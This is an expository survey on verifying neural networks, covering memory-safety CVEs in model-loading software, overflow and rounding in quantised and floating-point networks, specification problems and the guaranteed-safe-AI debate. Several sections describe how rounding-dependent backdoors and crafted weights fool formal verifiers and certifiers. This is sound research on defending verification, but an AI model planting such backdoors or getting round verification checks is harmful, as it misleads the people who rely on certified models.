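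The safeNLP problems come closest to a guarantee about language. One of their two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. An existing language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. A small classifier then sorts the lists, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box drawn around a sentence and its rewordings. The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces the numbers. If the language model places a rewording outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

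## Overflow and memory errors in the code that runs a network

The proofs about networks in the previous section treat a network as a function on exact numbers. A computer runs the network as a program that loads the weights from a file, reserves memory for each layer's values and does arithmetic in numbers of limited width. Like any other program, it can access memory out of bounds or overflow when adding numbers, and a proof about the function does not rule out either error.

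### Memory errors

Most people who build networks write in Python, which checks array positions at run time. But the libraries that do the heavy arithmetic are written in C++ and similar languages, which usually don't check them. Many of the programs that load and run trained models are written in these languages too.

One example is llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. A model file includes a vocabulary, the list of words and word fragments (tokens) that the model can read and write. Until June 2025, llama.cpp copied a token's text into a buffer roughly like this:

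```c
if (length < (int32_t) size)
  return -1;                /* the token does not fit */
memcpy(buf, token, size);   /* copy size bytes into buf */
```

Here `length` is the room in the buffer and `size` is the length of the token, a 64-bit number. The test converts `size` to a 32-bit signed integer before comparing the two. A token of 2,147,483,648 bytes, one more than the largest such integer, becomes −2,147,483,648. No buffer length is less than that, so the token passes the test and the program copies two gigabytes into a buffer that is far too small. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a model file with such a token. The CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records the bug as CVE-2025-49847. The Ariane 5 software attempted a similar conversion, but its processor raised an error, whereas llama.cpp continued with the wrong number.

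vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once, had a simpler bug, CVE-2025-62164. Users could send it arrays of numbers in place of a text prompt, including arrays in a sparse format, which lists only the non-zero values and their positions. To expand such an array, the software reserves a block of memory and writes each value at its stated position. PyTorch, the library that does the expansion, can first check that every position lies inside the block, but version 2.8 turned that check off by default. A request could therefore make the server write outside the block. This is `a[x] = 0` again, except that whoever sends the request chooses x.

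Neither bug depends on what the network has learned. A network could pass every robustness test and still come in a file that overflows a buffer. The remedies are also the traditional ones, though the mixture of languages complicates them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommended static analysis (checking code without running it) for the ordinary software around a model. They knew of no static analysis tools for Python based on formal methods, so they suggested that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical code in a language that has such tools. They also warned about the complications of C and C++, the usual languages for fast code.

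### Overflow in 8-bit networks

Developers often quantise a trained network, which means converting its weights and the values in its layers to small integers, commonly 8 bits long. This saves memory and time. An 8-bit signed integer lies between −128 and 127.

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the products in a register called the accumulator. If inputs and weights can reach 127, one product can reach 127 × 127 = 16,129. A 16-bit accumulator holds at most 32,767. Two such products total 32,258, which fits, but three total 48,387, which does not. Most hardware then wraps around and stores 48,387 − 65,536 = −17,149. If a ReLU follows, the neuron outputs 0 instead of its largest value. If −128 is also allowed, two products can overflow the accumulator, because 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768.

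C widens 16-bit numbers to `int` before adding them, so the addition stays in range. The error occurs when the program stores the result back in 16 bits. The standard leaves the outcome of that conversion to the compiler, so this kind of overflow is not undefined behaviour, and a tool that looks only for undefined behaviour would miss it.

The usual precaution is a 32-bit accumulator, which can sum 131,071 products of 8-bit numbers without overflowing, even in the worst case. But *A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) cites earlier findings that 16-bit accumulators can double the speed of some processors and that 8-bit ones can make them more than four times as energy-efficient.

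Bounding the weights makes a narrow accumulator safe. If no input is larger than 127 in absolute value, then

|w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …| ≤ 127 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

If the absolute weights add up to at most 258, the right-hand side is at most 127 × 258 = 32,766, one below the maximum. The same bound holds for every partial total, whatever order the processor adds the products in. If inputs can be −128, the limit on the weight total drops to 255, which matches the general formula that Colbert and colleagues derive. There must also be room in the range for any bias added in the same accumulator.

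The simplest form of interval analysis is enough to prove that a neuron can't overflow. It only requires adding up the absolute values of the neuron's weights, and the check takes one pass through a network of any size.

The difficulty is that few trained networks would pass. A total of 258 leaves room for two weights of 127 and one of 4, and a neuron may have hundreds of inputs. Colbert and colleagues therefore build the limit into training. They write the weights of each neuron as

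w = g · v / (|v₁| + |v₂| + …),

so that g is the sum of the absolute weights. Training adjusts g and v separately but cannot raise g above the limit. When the method converts the weights to integers, it rounds them towards zero, because rounding a weight up could push the sum over the limit. Many weights end up at exactly zero. The experiments covered networks that classify images and networks that sharpen them, on chips whose circuits the user can configure. Compared with 32-bit accumulators, the method reduced the circuitry needed by a factor of up to 2.3 on average, and the networks kept 99.2% of the accuracy of the floating-point originals.

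A follow-up, *A2Q+* (2024), found the limit stricter than necessary and replaced it with a looser one that still rules out overflow. Slack can come from the fact that inputs are never negative after a ReLU, so they might range from 0 to 255. The total is then highest when every input with a positive weight is 255 and every other input is 0, so the negative weights don't affect the maximum. It is enough for the positive weights to add up to at most 128 and the negative ones to at least −128. The absolute values of the weights can then total up to 256, whereas the simple bound allows only 128.

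Some hardware clips an overflowing total to the maximum instead of wrapping around. Clipping makes individual errors smaller, but the result depends on the order of the additions. With a limit of 32,767, the sum 30,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 gives 22,767, while 30,000 − 10,000 + 10,000 gives 30,000. In a small test on handwritten digits, Colbert and colleagues found that with very narrow accumulators, networks trained to avoid overflow were more accurate than networks that wrapped around or clipped.

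### Infinity, NaN and rounding

Unquantised networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which store a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format has about seven decimal digits and a maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A larger result becomes infinity. Operations with no sensible answer, such as infinity divided by infinity, give NaN ("not a number").

Overflow and NaN ("not a number") can both arise in softmax, the formula that many classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. For each score x, softmax divides eˣ by the sum of these exponentials over all scores. With scores of 100 and 0, the first probability should be almost exactly 1. But e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which overflows to infinity in 32-bit floating point, so the program divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. Programmers avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from all of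 them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the largest exponential e⁰ = 1.

Most processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which defines infinity and NaN, so the program keeps running and passes them to the next layer. NaN can also go undetected by a safety check, because any size comparison with NaN is false. The tests `if (y > 1) stop();` and `if (!(y <= 1)) stop();` are equivalent for real numbers, but only the second calls `stop()` when y is NaN.

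Rounding is more pervasive, because it can affect almost every operation. From 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 upwards, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are at least 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Adding from left to right,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

Manino and colleagues give an example that involves no large numbers. SoftSign is the activation function x / (|x| + 1). It never decreases over the real numbers, but it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, where softsign(15) is 15/16 = 0.9375 and softsign(15.0000029) is slightly smaller, about 0.93749994.

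The cause is the addition in the denominator. Just below 16, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, and the second input is three of these steps above 15. Adding 1 moves the number past 16, where the steps are twice as large. Three small steps make one and a half large ones, which the processor rounds up to two. The denominator therefore grows by four small steps and the numerator by only three, which is enough to make the fraction fall.

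A program that asserts `softsign(x2) >= softsign(x1)` whenever `x2 >= x1` therefore violates its specification, even though the property holds for real numbers. The error here is only 0.00000006. Whether such errors matter depends on how the rest of the network processes them.

### Attacks on verified networks

If rounding changes a network's output by at most E, a proof that the exact function f satisfies f(x) ≥ 0 shows only that the program f̂ that computes it satisfies f̂(x) ≥ −E. If the proof leaves a margin larger than E, the property also holds for the program. A verifier that models the network in real arithmetic does not compute E, so an attacker can look for inputs where the margin is too small, or design a network in which E is large.

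Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a program misclassifies even though a verifier has ruled this out. They tested two small image classifiers with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being misclassified, and then made tiny random changes to that image until the program misclassified it. They tried 64 images on each of five standard ways of computing the network's layers, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fast Winograd algorithm, which introduces more rounding error than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

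This attack failed against CROWN, an earlier relative of α,β-CROWN, because CROWN's bounds are looser. It could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digit images, so it produced no false proofs about them. Jia and Rinard then built a different network that did fool CROWN. This matters if, for example, a company accepts networks from outside based on a robustness proof.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker who chooses a network's weights can hide large changes in its behavior. They added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, or the 64-bit equivalent, to a classifier of handwritten digits. The neuron's output depends on the computer's number format, so the attacker can make the rest of the network behave differently in different formats. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11%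 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Other versions of the backdoor detected the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network was 98.11% accurate when it received ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it received them one at a time. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed both the backdoor that depends on the number format and the best-hidden of the order-dependent backdoors, although none of the eight computing set-ups in the experiment triggered the latter.

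Even if a verifier does its own calculations exactly, its proof covers the exact function rather than the program, which rounds its results. Interval analysis can give a valid proof about the program if it follows the program's order of operations and rounds its bounds outwards. But on parallel hardware that order can vary from run to run, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

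The risk to a network that nobody has tampered with is a separate question. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. It computes a constant L, the most that the gap between two classes' scores can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the winning class leads every other by more than L × ε, all inputs within distance ε must get the same classification. The certifier does this calculation exactly, but it assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact too.

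On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter. An extensive search found none at the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3. The bounds were loose enough to absorb the rounding errors, although nothing in the certifier guaranteed this.

Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost perfectly cancel. But near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 0.3 is rounded to 0.3125. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the program classified differently. The same alteration to a classifier of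 small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates.

### Verifying the code itself

A more direct approach is to verify the program instead of the exact function. Tools such as those in SV-COMP already reason about C code at the level of individual bits, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested how well this works for networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, each with a safety property. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

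The researchers knew in advance that 450 of the properties hold and 462 do not. For a function of one 32-bit number, they tried all 4.3 billion inputs. They built other programs so that the answer follows from the construction, like the networks that encode logical formulas in the previous section. A third group came from VNN-COMP, where tools had already found counterexamples. They removed two of the 208 violated properties in that group because none of their counterexamples still worked in C, which shows that rounding can remove a violation as well as introduce one.

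The researchers gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. In the table, a false alarm is a violation reported for a property that holds, and a missed violation is a program wrongly declared safe.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Missed violations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
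| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct and 3% were wrong. ESBMC was the most successful of the tools that made no mistakes. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they ran the version from the 2024 competition unchanged.

Many failures come from the standard mathematical library. Activation functions often need exponentials or hyperbolic tangents, and the C99 standard does not specify how accurately a library must compute them. 2LS stops when it finds such a function. CBMC usually assumes that the function can return any number, or any number in a plausible range, and then reports violations that depend on impossible values. Interval analysis raises false alarms for the same reason.

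When Manino and colleagues supplied the missing code by including the C source of the MUSL library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct answers. But the tools also had more code to analyse. ESBMC's correct answers fell from 162 to 147, and it raised three false alarms. 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer no longer produced any answers.

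The other main obstacle is size. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about a single layer with between 2 and 10 values, but fewer than 10% in any category of complete networks. For the control networks from VNN-COMP, which have 64 to 256 neurons per layer, the average was 3%, and CBMC produced all of those answers.

Progress since then has been uneven. The first version of the benchmark joined SV-COMP for the 2024 contest, and developers fixed many wrong verdicts beforehand. ESBMC's 2023 version gives 295 wrong answers on the current benchmark, 210 of them missed violations. Part of the cause was a faulty implementation of one proof technique, which the benchmark exposed. The 2024 version gives no wrong answers. The 2025 version solves 231 problems but gives ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gives none but solves only 114 problems. The current benchmark became part of SV-COMP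 in 2026 and had a smaller effect than the first version.

### Why limited precision makes proofs harder

One possible explanation for these results is that verification is inherently harder when numbers have limited width. Finding a violation is NP-complete for networks that use exact numbers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

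Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification is PSPACE-complete if the specification is about bits and the width of the numbers is given as part of the problem. This holds for fixed-point numbers, and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a set number of bits. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write down, but each network input then has a million bits. A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem description, and too long to check quickly.

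This cannot happen once a network is stored in its final format, such as 8-bit integers. A counterexample is short, and checking it means running the network once, so the problem is NP-complete, just as it is for exact numbers. If the specification is a set of linear inequalities, the problem is NP-complete in all the settings that Alsmann and colleagues consider. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that the problem becomes harder if faults can alter the stored weights.

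For networks in actual use, then, worst-case theory does not explain why software verifiers do so badly. A likelier reason is that rounding spoils the algebra that network verifiers rely on. The two-input example in the previous section worked because

(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

This is false in 32-bit arithmetic. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.00000001, both brackets round to 1 and the result is 0. A tool that models the program exactly therefore can't cancel the two copies of x₁. It has to represent each addition, including its rounding, as a circuit of bits, and a network contains thousands of additions.

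Quantised networks avoid part of this problem. As long as no sum overflows, integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order. Limiting the absolute values of the weights guarantees that no sum overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as one way to make the program match the function that the verifier analyses.

### Leaving room for rounding

Murray keeps the proof about exact numbers and adds an allowance for rounding. If m is the computed lead of the winning class over another class, the original test was m > L × ε. The new one is

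m > L × ε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input and E₂ bounds it at every input within distance ε. Both are necessary because the argument compares two runs of the program, and each run has its own errors.

The certifier works through the network layer by layer. For each layer, it first shows that no value can overflow to infinity by bounding the sum of the absolute products, as with 8-bit integers, and adding a little for rounding. It then bounds how far rounding could have moved the layer's outputs, and uses that bound in the overflow check for the next layer. The error bounds hold for any order of additions, so they also cover hardware that changes the order from run to run.

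The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and on the altered networks it approved nothing at the usual distances. On ordinary networks, the share of test images with a certificate fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% for handwritten digits, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for small colour photographs. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well, to measure some of the errors instead of assuming the worst, raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the error bounds are so large that the method certifies nothing.

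Murray's results cover simple networks in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The activation function must involve no rounding of its own, which allows ReLU but excludes SoftSign. The Rocq proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

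## Where the definition of a bad outcome comes from

All the proofs described so far start from a property that somebody had already stated. For `a[x] = 0`, the C standard supplies the property that the index must lie inside the array. The same rule applies to a video game and a heart monitor, so a memory-safety checker can examine a program without information about its purpose.

No comparable rule defines a bad outcome for a network that reads road signs. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit, it has still done the arithmetic its weights specify, and neither the programming language nor the theory of networks makes that label an error. This is probably the most cited difference between verifying software and verifying networks, although part of it comes from comparing different kinds of properties.

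### Perception without a specification

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) argues that when a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of its task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. For a network that detects pedestrians, a specification of the general form x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out would need D_in to contain every image that shows a pedestrian. Somebody would have to define which lists of pixel values show a person, in any clothing and any weather, possibly half hidden by a parked car. Bollig observes, about pictures of dogs and cats, that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need a network, because the definition could be used to classify the images.

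People easily recognise pedestrians without being able to define one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) cites evidence that rules capture human categories only partly, and that people also need examples. It suggests that some functions may therefore require machine learning.

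The training examples then take the place of the specification. Each labelled photograph specifies the right answer for one image, and even ten million leave it undefined for almost every other possible image. Training fits the network to these examples but does not verify its behaviour, so agreement with them is weak evidence that it handles other images correctly.

Partial specifications are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists what engineers would have to add to "detect a pedestrian in the road" before they could use it as a requirement: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, the distance and amount of occlusion at which the network must still detect one, and how many times in a row it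 can miss one before the vehicle does something unsafe. Engineers can put numbers on the distance and the misses, but defining the characteristics of a pedestrian is the problem they started with.

Another approach extracts rules from the network after training. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that runs a network on many inputs, records the neuron values in an inner layer, and looks for patterns that always accompany a particular answer. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, one pattern covered 917 training images that the network correctly read as a 2. On new images that fitted the pattern, the network correctly read a 2 in 94.66% of cases, but the pattern covered only 18.44% of the 2s the network read correctly. The tool can also use a verifier to try to prove a rule for a whole region of inputs. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, if necessary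 to a single image. These rules describe what the network does, but people's labels still determine whether its answers are right.

### Generic and task-specific properties

The rule against out-of-bounds writes is generic: it applies to a program that somebody wrote, whatever the program is for. Misreading an image breaks a rule that is specific to one task, and the system that breaks it was learned. The table also covers generic rules for learned systems and task-specific rules for written programs.

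| | Written program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic property** | No access outside an array; no signed overflow in C; no division by zero | No NaN; no overflow in an 8-bit network's accumulator; class probabilities between 0 and 1 |
| **Task-specific property, easy to state** | The output list is in order and has the same items as the input | The same, for a network trained to sort; for ACAS Xu, no "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and dead ahead |
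| **Task-specific property, hard to state** | After an error, the Ariane 5 unit does whatever is best for the flight | Every image of a pedestrian gets the label "pedestrian" |

Generic properties of networks are as precise as those of programs, and some, such as the absence of accumulator overflow, are easier to prove.

How hard a task-specific property is to define depends on the task. Seshia and colleagues' use cases include networks that learn to sort, and they note that the traditional specifications of programs apply to these networks. A hand-written pedestrian detector would lack a specification just as a trained one does. Ordinary software can also be hard to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses translating programs from C into Rust. The translation should do the same as the original, but the two programs can have very different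 structures, and defining "the same" is easy only in some cases.

Most of the contrast therefore comes from comparing a generic property with a task-specific one. The contrast looks like a fact about machine learning because developers tend to use learning for tasks they cannot specify. Salay and colleagues propose that a safety standard could enforce this division by requiring conventional programming for any function that engineers can specify completely.

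Learning itself makes some difference, because a team can train a working pedestrian detector without anyone having decided whether someone on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. A programmer who writes the detector by hand has to make that decision, and a colleague can read it in the code and object to it.

Generic properties are also less useful for a network. Proving memory safety rules out a large class of serious failures in any program, but proving that a network never produces NaN rules out very few misread signs. Burton similarly argues that the established methods against pointer errors and division by zero suit the software that trains and runs a model but are poor at finding errors caused by gaps in the training data.

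Even the generic definitions are partly conventions, as C's different rules for signed and unsigned overflow suggest. Java's signed integers wrap around on overflow, and Python's integers grow as needed, so an addition that breaks a rule in C may break none in those languages.

The conventions can also miss what people care about. Suppose a server keeps many users' messages in one array and, by mistake, reads past the end of one message into the next. Every access stays inside the array, so the program is memory-safe even though it shows one user another user's private message. To rule this out, somebody has to write a task-specific property about messages.

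### Local robustness as a substitute

Since nobody can state the right answer for every image, researchers often prove local robustness, which means that the classification stays the same for all images within distance ε of a chosen image. This property is nearly generic, because the formula is the same for any classifier and a verifier needs only the network, an image and a value for ε.

People can often make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. A proof of robustness shows that no change up to size ε can do this to a particular image. The proof covers only images within ε of one on which somebody has run the verifier, though, and a camera will almost never record another image that close.

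The formula also compares the network's answers only with each other, so a classifier that answers "stop sign" to everything counts as perfectly robust. If a network misreads a particular stop sign as a speed limit, proving that it is robust there proves that it misreads every image in the box. Many researchers therefore require the correct label throughout the box, as Seshia and colleagues do in one version of their definition. This requirement rules out both examples, but a person has to supply the correct label for each chosen image.

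Somebody also has to choose ε, and no value suits all images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image. A classifier robust at ε = 0.5 around every image would have to give them all the same label.

Much smaller distances can cause the same problem. In a night photograph of a pedestrian in dark clothes, the pedestrian's pixels might differ from the background by at most 8 steps out of 255. An image of the same road without the pedestrian would then lie in the box with ε = 8/255, a common choice in research. A robust network would have to give the same answer for both images, so it would either miss the pedestrian or report one on an empty road.

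The box also leaves out changes that hardly matter. If a white sign on a dark background moves one pixel to the left, the picture looks the same, but the pixels along the sign's edges change by almost the full range.

Seshia and colleagues propose measuring distance between scenes instead of between images. A scene might consist of the positions of the cars and pedestrians, the shape of the road and the lighting. If two scenes are similar, the network should give similar outputs for their images. Moving a pedestrian slightly would then count as a small change, however many pixels it affects. But engineers would have to define the features of a scene, how a scene becomes an image, and what "similar" means for both scenes and outputs. The proposal also leaves open which errors are dangerous. For example, a car that mistakes a bus for a lorry will probably still brake in time.

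### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues' main reply to the missing specification is to state the requirement for the vehicle instead of the network. Their example is an automatic emergency brake. A camera sends images to a network that detects obstacles, and a controller uses the network's output to operate the brakes. The requirement is

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ],

where G again means "at every step of every run". In words, while the car is moving, its distance from every obstacle must exceed Δ. This is a safety property in the 1985 sense, and it contains no reference to pixels or labels.

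Engineers can work out some requirements for the network from it. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, the system takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking. If Δ is 2 metres and the obstacle is stationary, the network must detect it at least 37 metres away.

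This calculation gives the distance at which the network must detect an obstacle, but it does not determine which images contain one. Seshia and colleagues describe earlier work that derived constraints on a network's inputs from the requirement for the whole vehicle. These constraints help a tool decide where to search for dangerous failures, but they are not a specification of the network.

The requirement also depends on assumptions about the car's surroundings. If a child steps out one metre in front of the moving car, the car violates the rule however good the network is. A proof therefore needs a model of the environment that excludes this event, and the guarantee doesn't apply on a street where the event happens. Like Lamport's idle producer, a car that never moves satisfies the rule.

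### A drug-dosing controller

The whole argument can be carried through when the environment is simpler. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. Every 12 hours the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and learned from simulated treatments of 50 patients.

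The system property is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the network gives. A network verifier can't check this directly, because it can check only one use of the network at a time, and the property covers an unlimited number of doses and depends on how the body absorbs and removes the drug. The researchers therefore looked for a property of a single dose that would imply the system property.

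They model the concentration at time t after a dose D as

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it removes it, and V the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration rises, peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it can be written as K × D, where K depends only on the patient's constants. If f(c) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration c, the network property is

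c + K × f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe.

It must hold for all the permitted temperatures, blood counts, ages and weights.

As a made-up example, let kₐ be 1 per hour, kₑ be 0.1 per hour and V be 50 litres. The drug's concentration then peaks after about 2.6 hours, and K is about 0.0155 milligrams per litre for each milligram of drug. If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the blood already contains 12, the largest permitted dose is (20 − 12) / 0.0155, or about 516 milligrams.

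The proof that this is enough goes dose by dose. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose. The time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so what remains of every earlier dose can only decline. The new dose adds at most K × f(c) to the current concentration c, and the network property guarantees that the total stays within the limit. The same argument applies to every later dose.

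For a given patient, K is a fixed number, so the network property is a linear inequality of the kind network verifiers handle. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, checks this property, and Rocq checks the argument about repeated doses, including the exponentials. Sirman and colleagues wrote the specification once in the Vehicle language, which translates it for both tools.

Several assumptions remain, most of them about the patient. The equation treats the body as one well-mixed volume, but more accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several. It also describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals usually give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. The constants must be right for the patient throughout treatment. If the kidneys begin to fail, the body removes the drug more slowly than kₑ predicts, and the concentration could exceed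 the limit.

The theorem also has a gap. Its total concentration adds up the doses given during treatment but omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though the first dose depends on it. This is probably easy to fix, since the network property covers every starting concentration up to the limit and the older drug should only decline.

Rocq also accepts the result about the network as an axiom, without a proof that it could check, so a bug in Vehicle or Marabou could invalidate the conclusion. Marabou's lack of support for strict inequalities affected the property itself. Checking "at most" requires a search for values strictly above the limit, so the researchers had Marabou check "less than" instead and treated concentrations in the top 1% of the safe range separately. For those concentrations, the network must propose a dose below a small threshold, which the proof counts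 as zero.

Finally, the property covers only overdoses. A network that always prescribed a near-zero dose would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they built it to demonstrate the method.

The method works here because the system property is about drug concentration, which the network receives as an input. An emergency-braking network receives pixels, but the braking rule is about distances. A proof connecting the two would need a definition of which images show an obstacle at which distance, which is the specification that was missing in the first place.

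### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar division of work for AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than today's. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the model. In *Vancomycert*, these are the equation for drug concentration, the limit C_safe, and the combination of Marabou and Rocq. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider, to mean the most important requirements of any kind. They also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

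Dalrymple and colleagues argue for it by pointing to the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

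Safety specifications are hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything in the world, so a precise rule would need an extremely detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable proxy for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Even with perfect information, people would disagree about whether some advice was harmful.

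In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, presents the critics' case that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone who doubted that the AI system was safe must now be convinced that the world model matches the world. Parts of the world are also unknown. An earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro was for DNA synthesis machines to provably refuse to make certain dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and objected that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says that engineers have known about such practical limits for decades, and urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near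 term.

Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that only predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for a proof. Interval analysis relies on the same idea. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, instead of predicting the whole illness. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

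In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro instead suggests that a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences. The proof would then only have to show that the machine never makes any other sequence, a property that is easy to state precisely. The biological judgement about which sequences to permit would be made by the board, outside the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Calculating the bound requires a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to get if the model might be wrong in ways nobody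 has thought of.

Both sides agree that safety can't be formally defined for chatbots. Ammann writes that natural language is too open a domain, and that the approach is better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid. Hatfield-Dodds replies that advocates cite closed domains like these to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. This is the strongest objection, and to answer it, advocates would have to show that guarantees in closed domains prevent a large share of the harm that general systems could do. Ammann's best candidate for such a domain is computer security, because verified software would leave attackers, human or AI, with fewer ways in.

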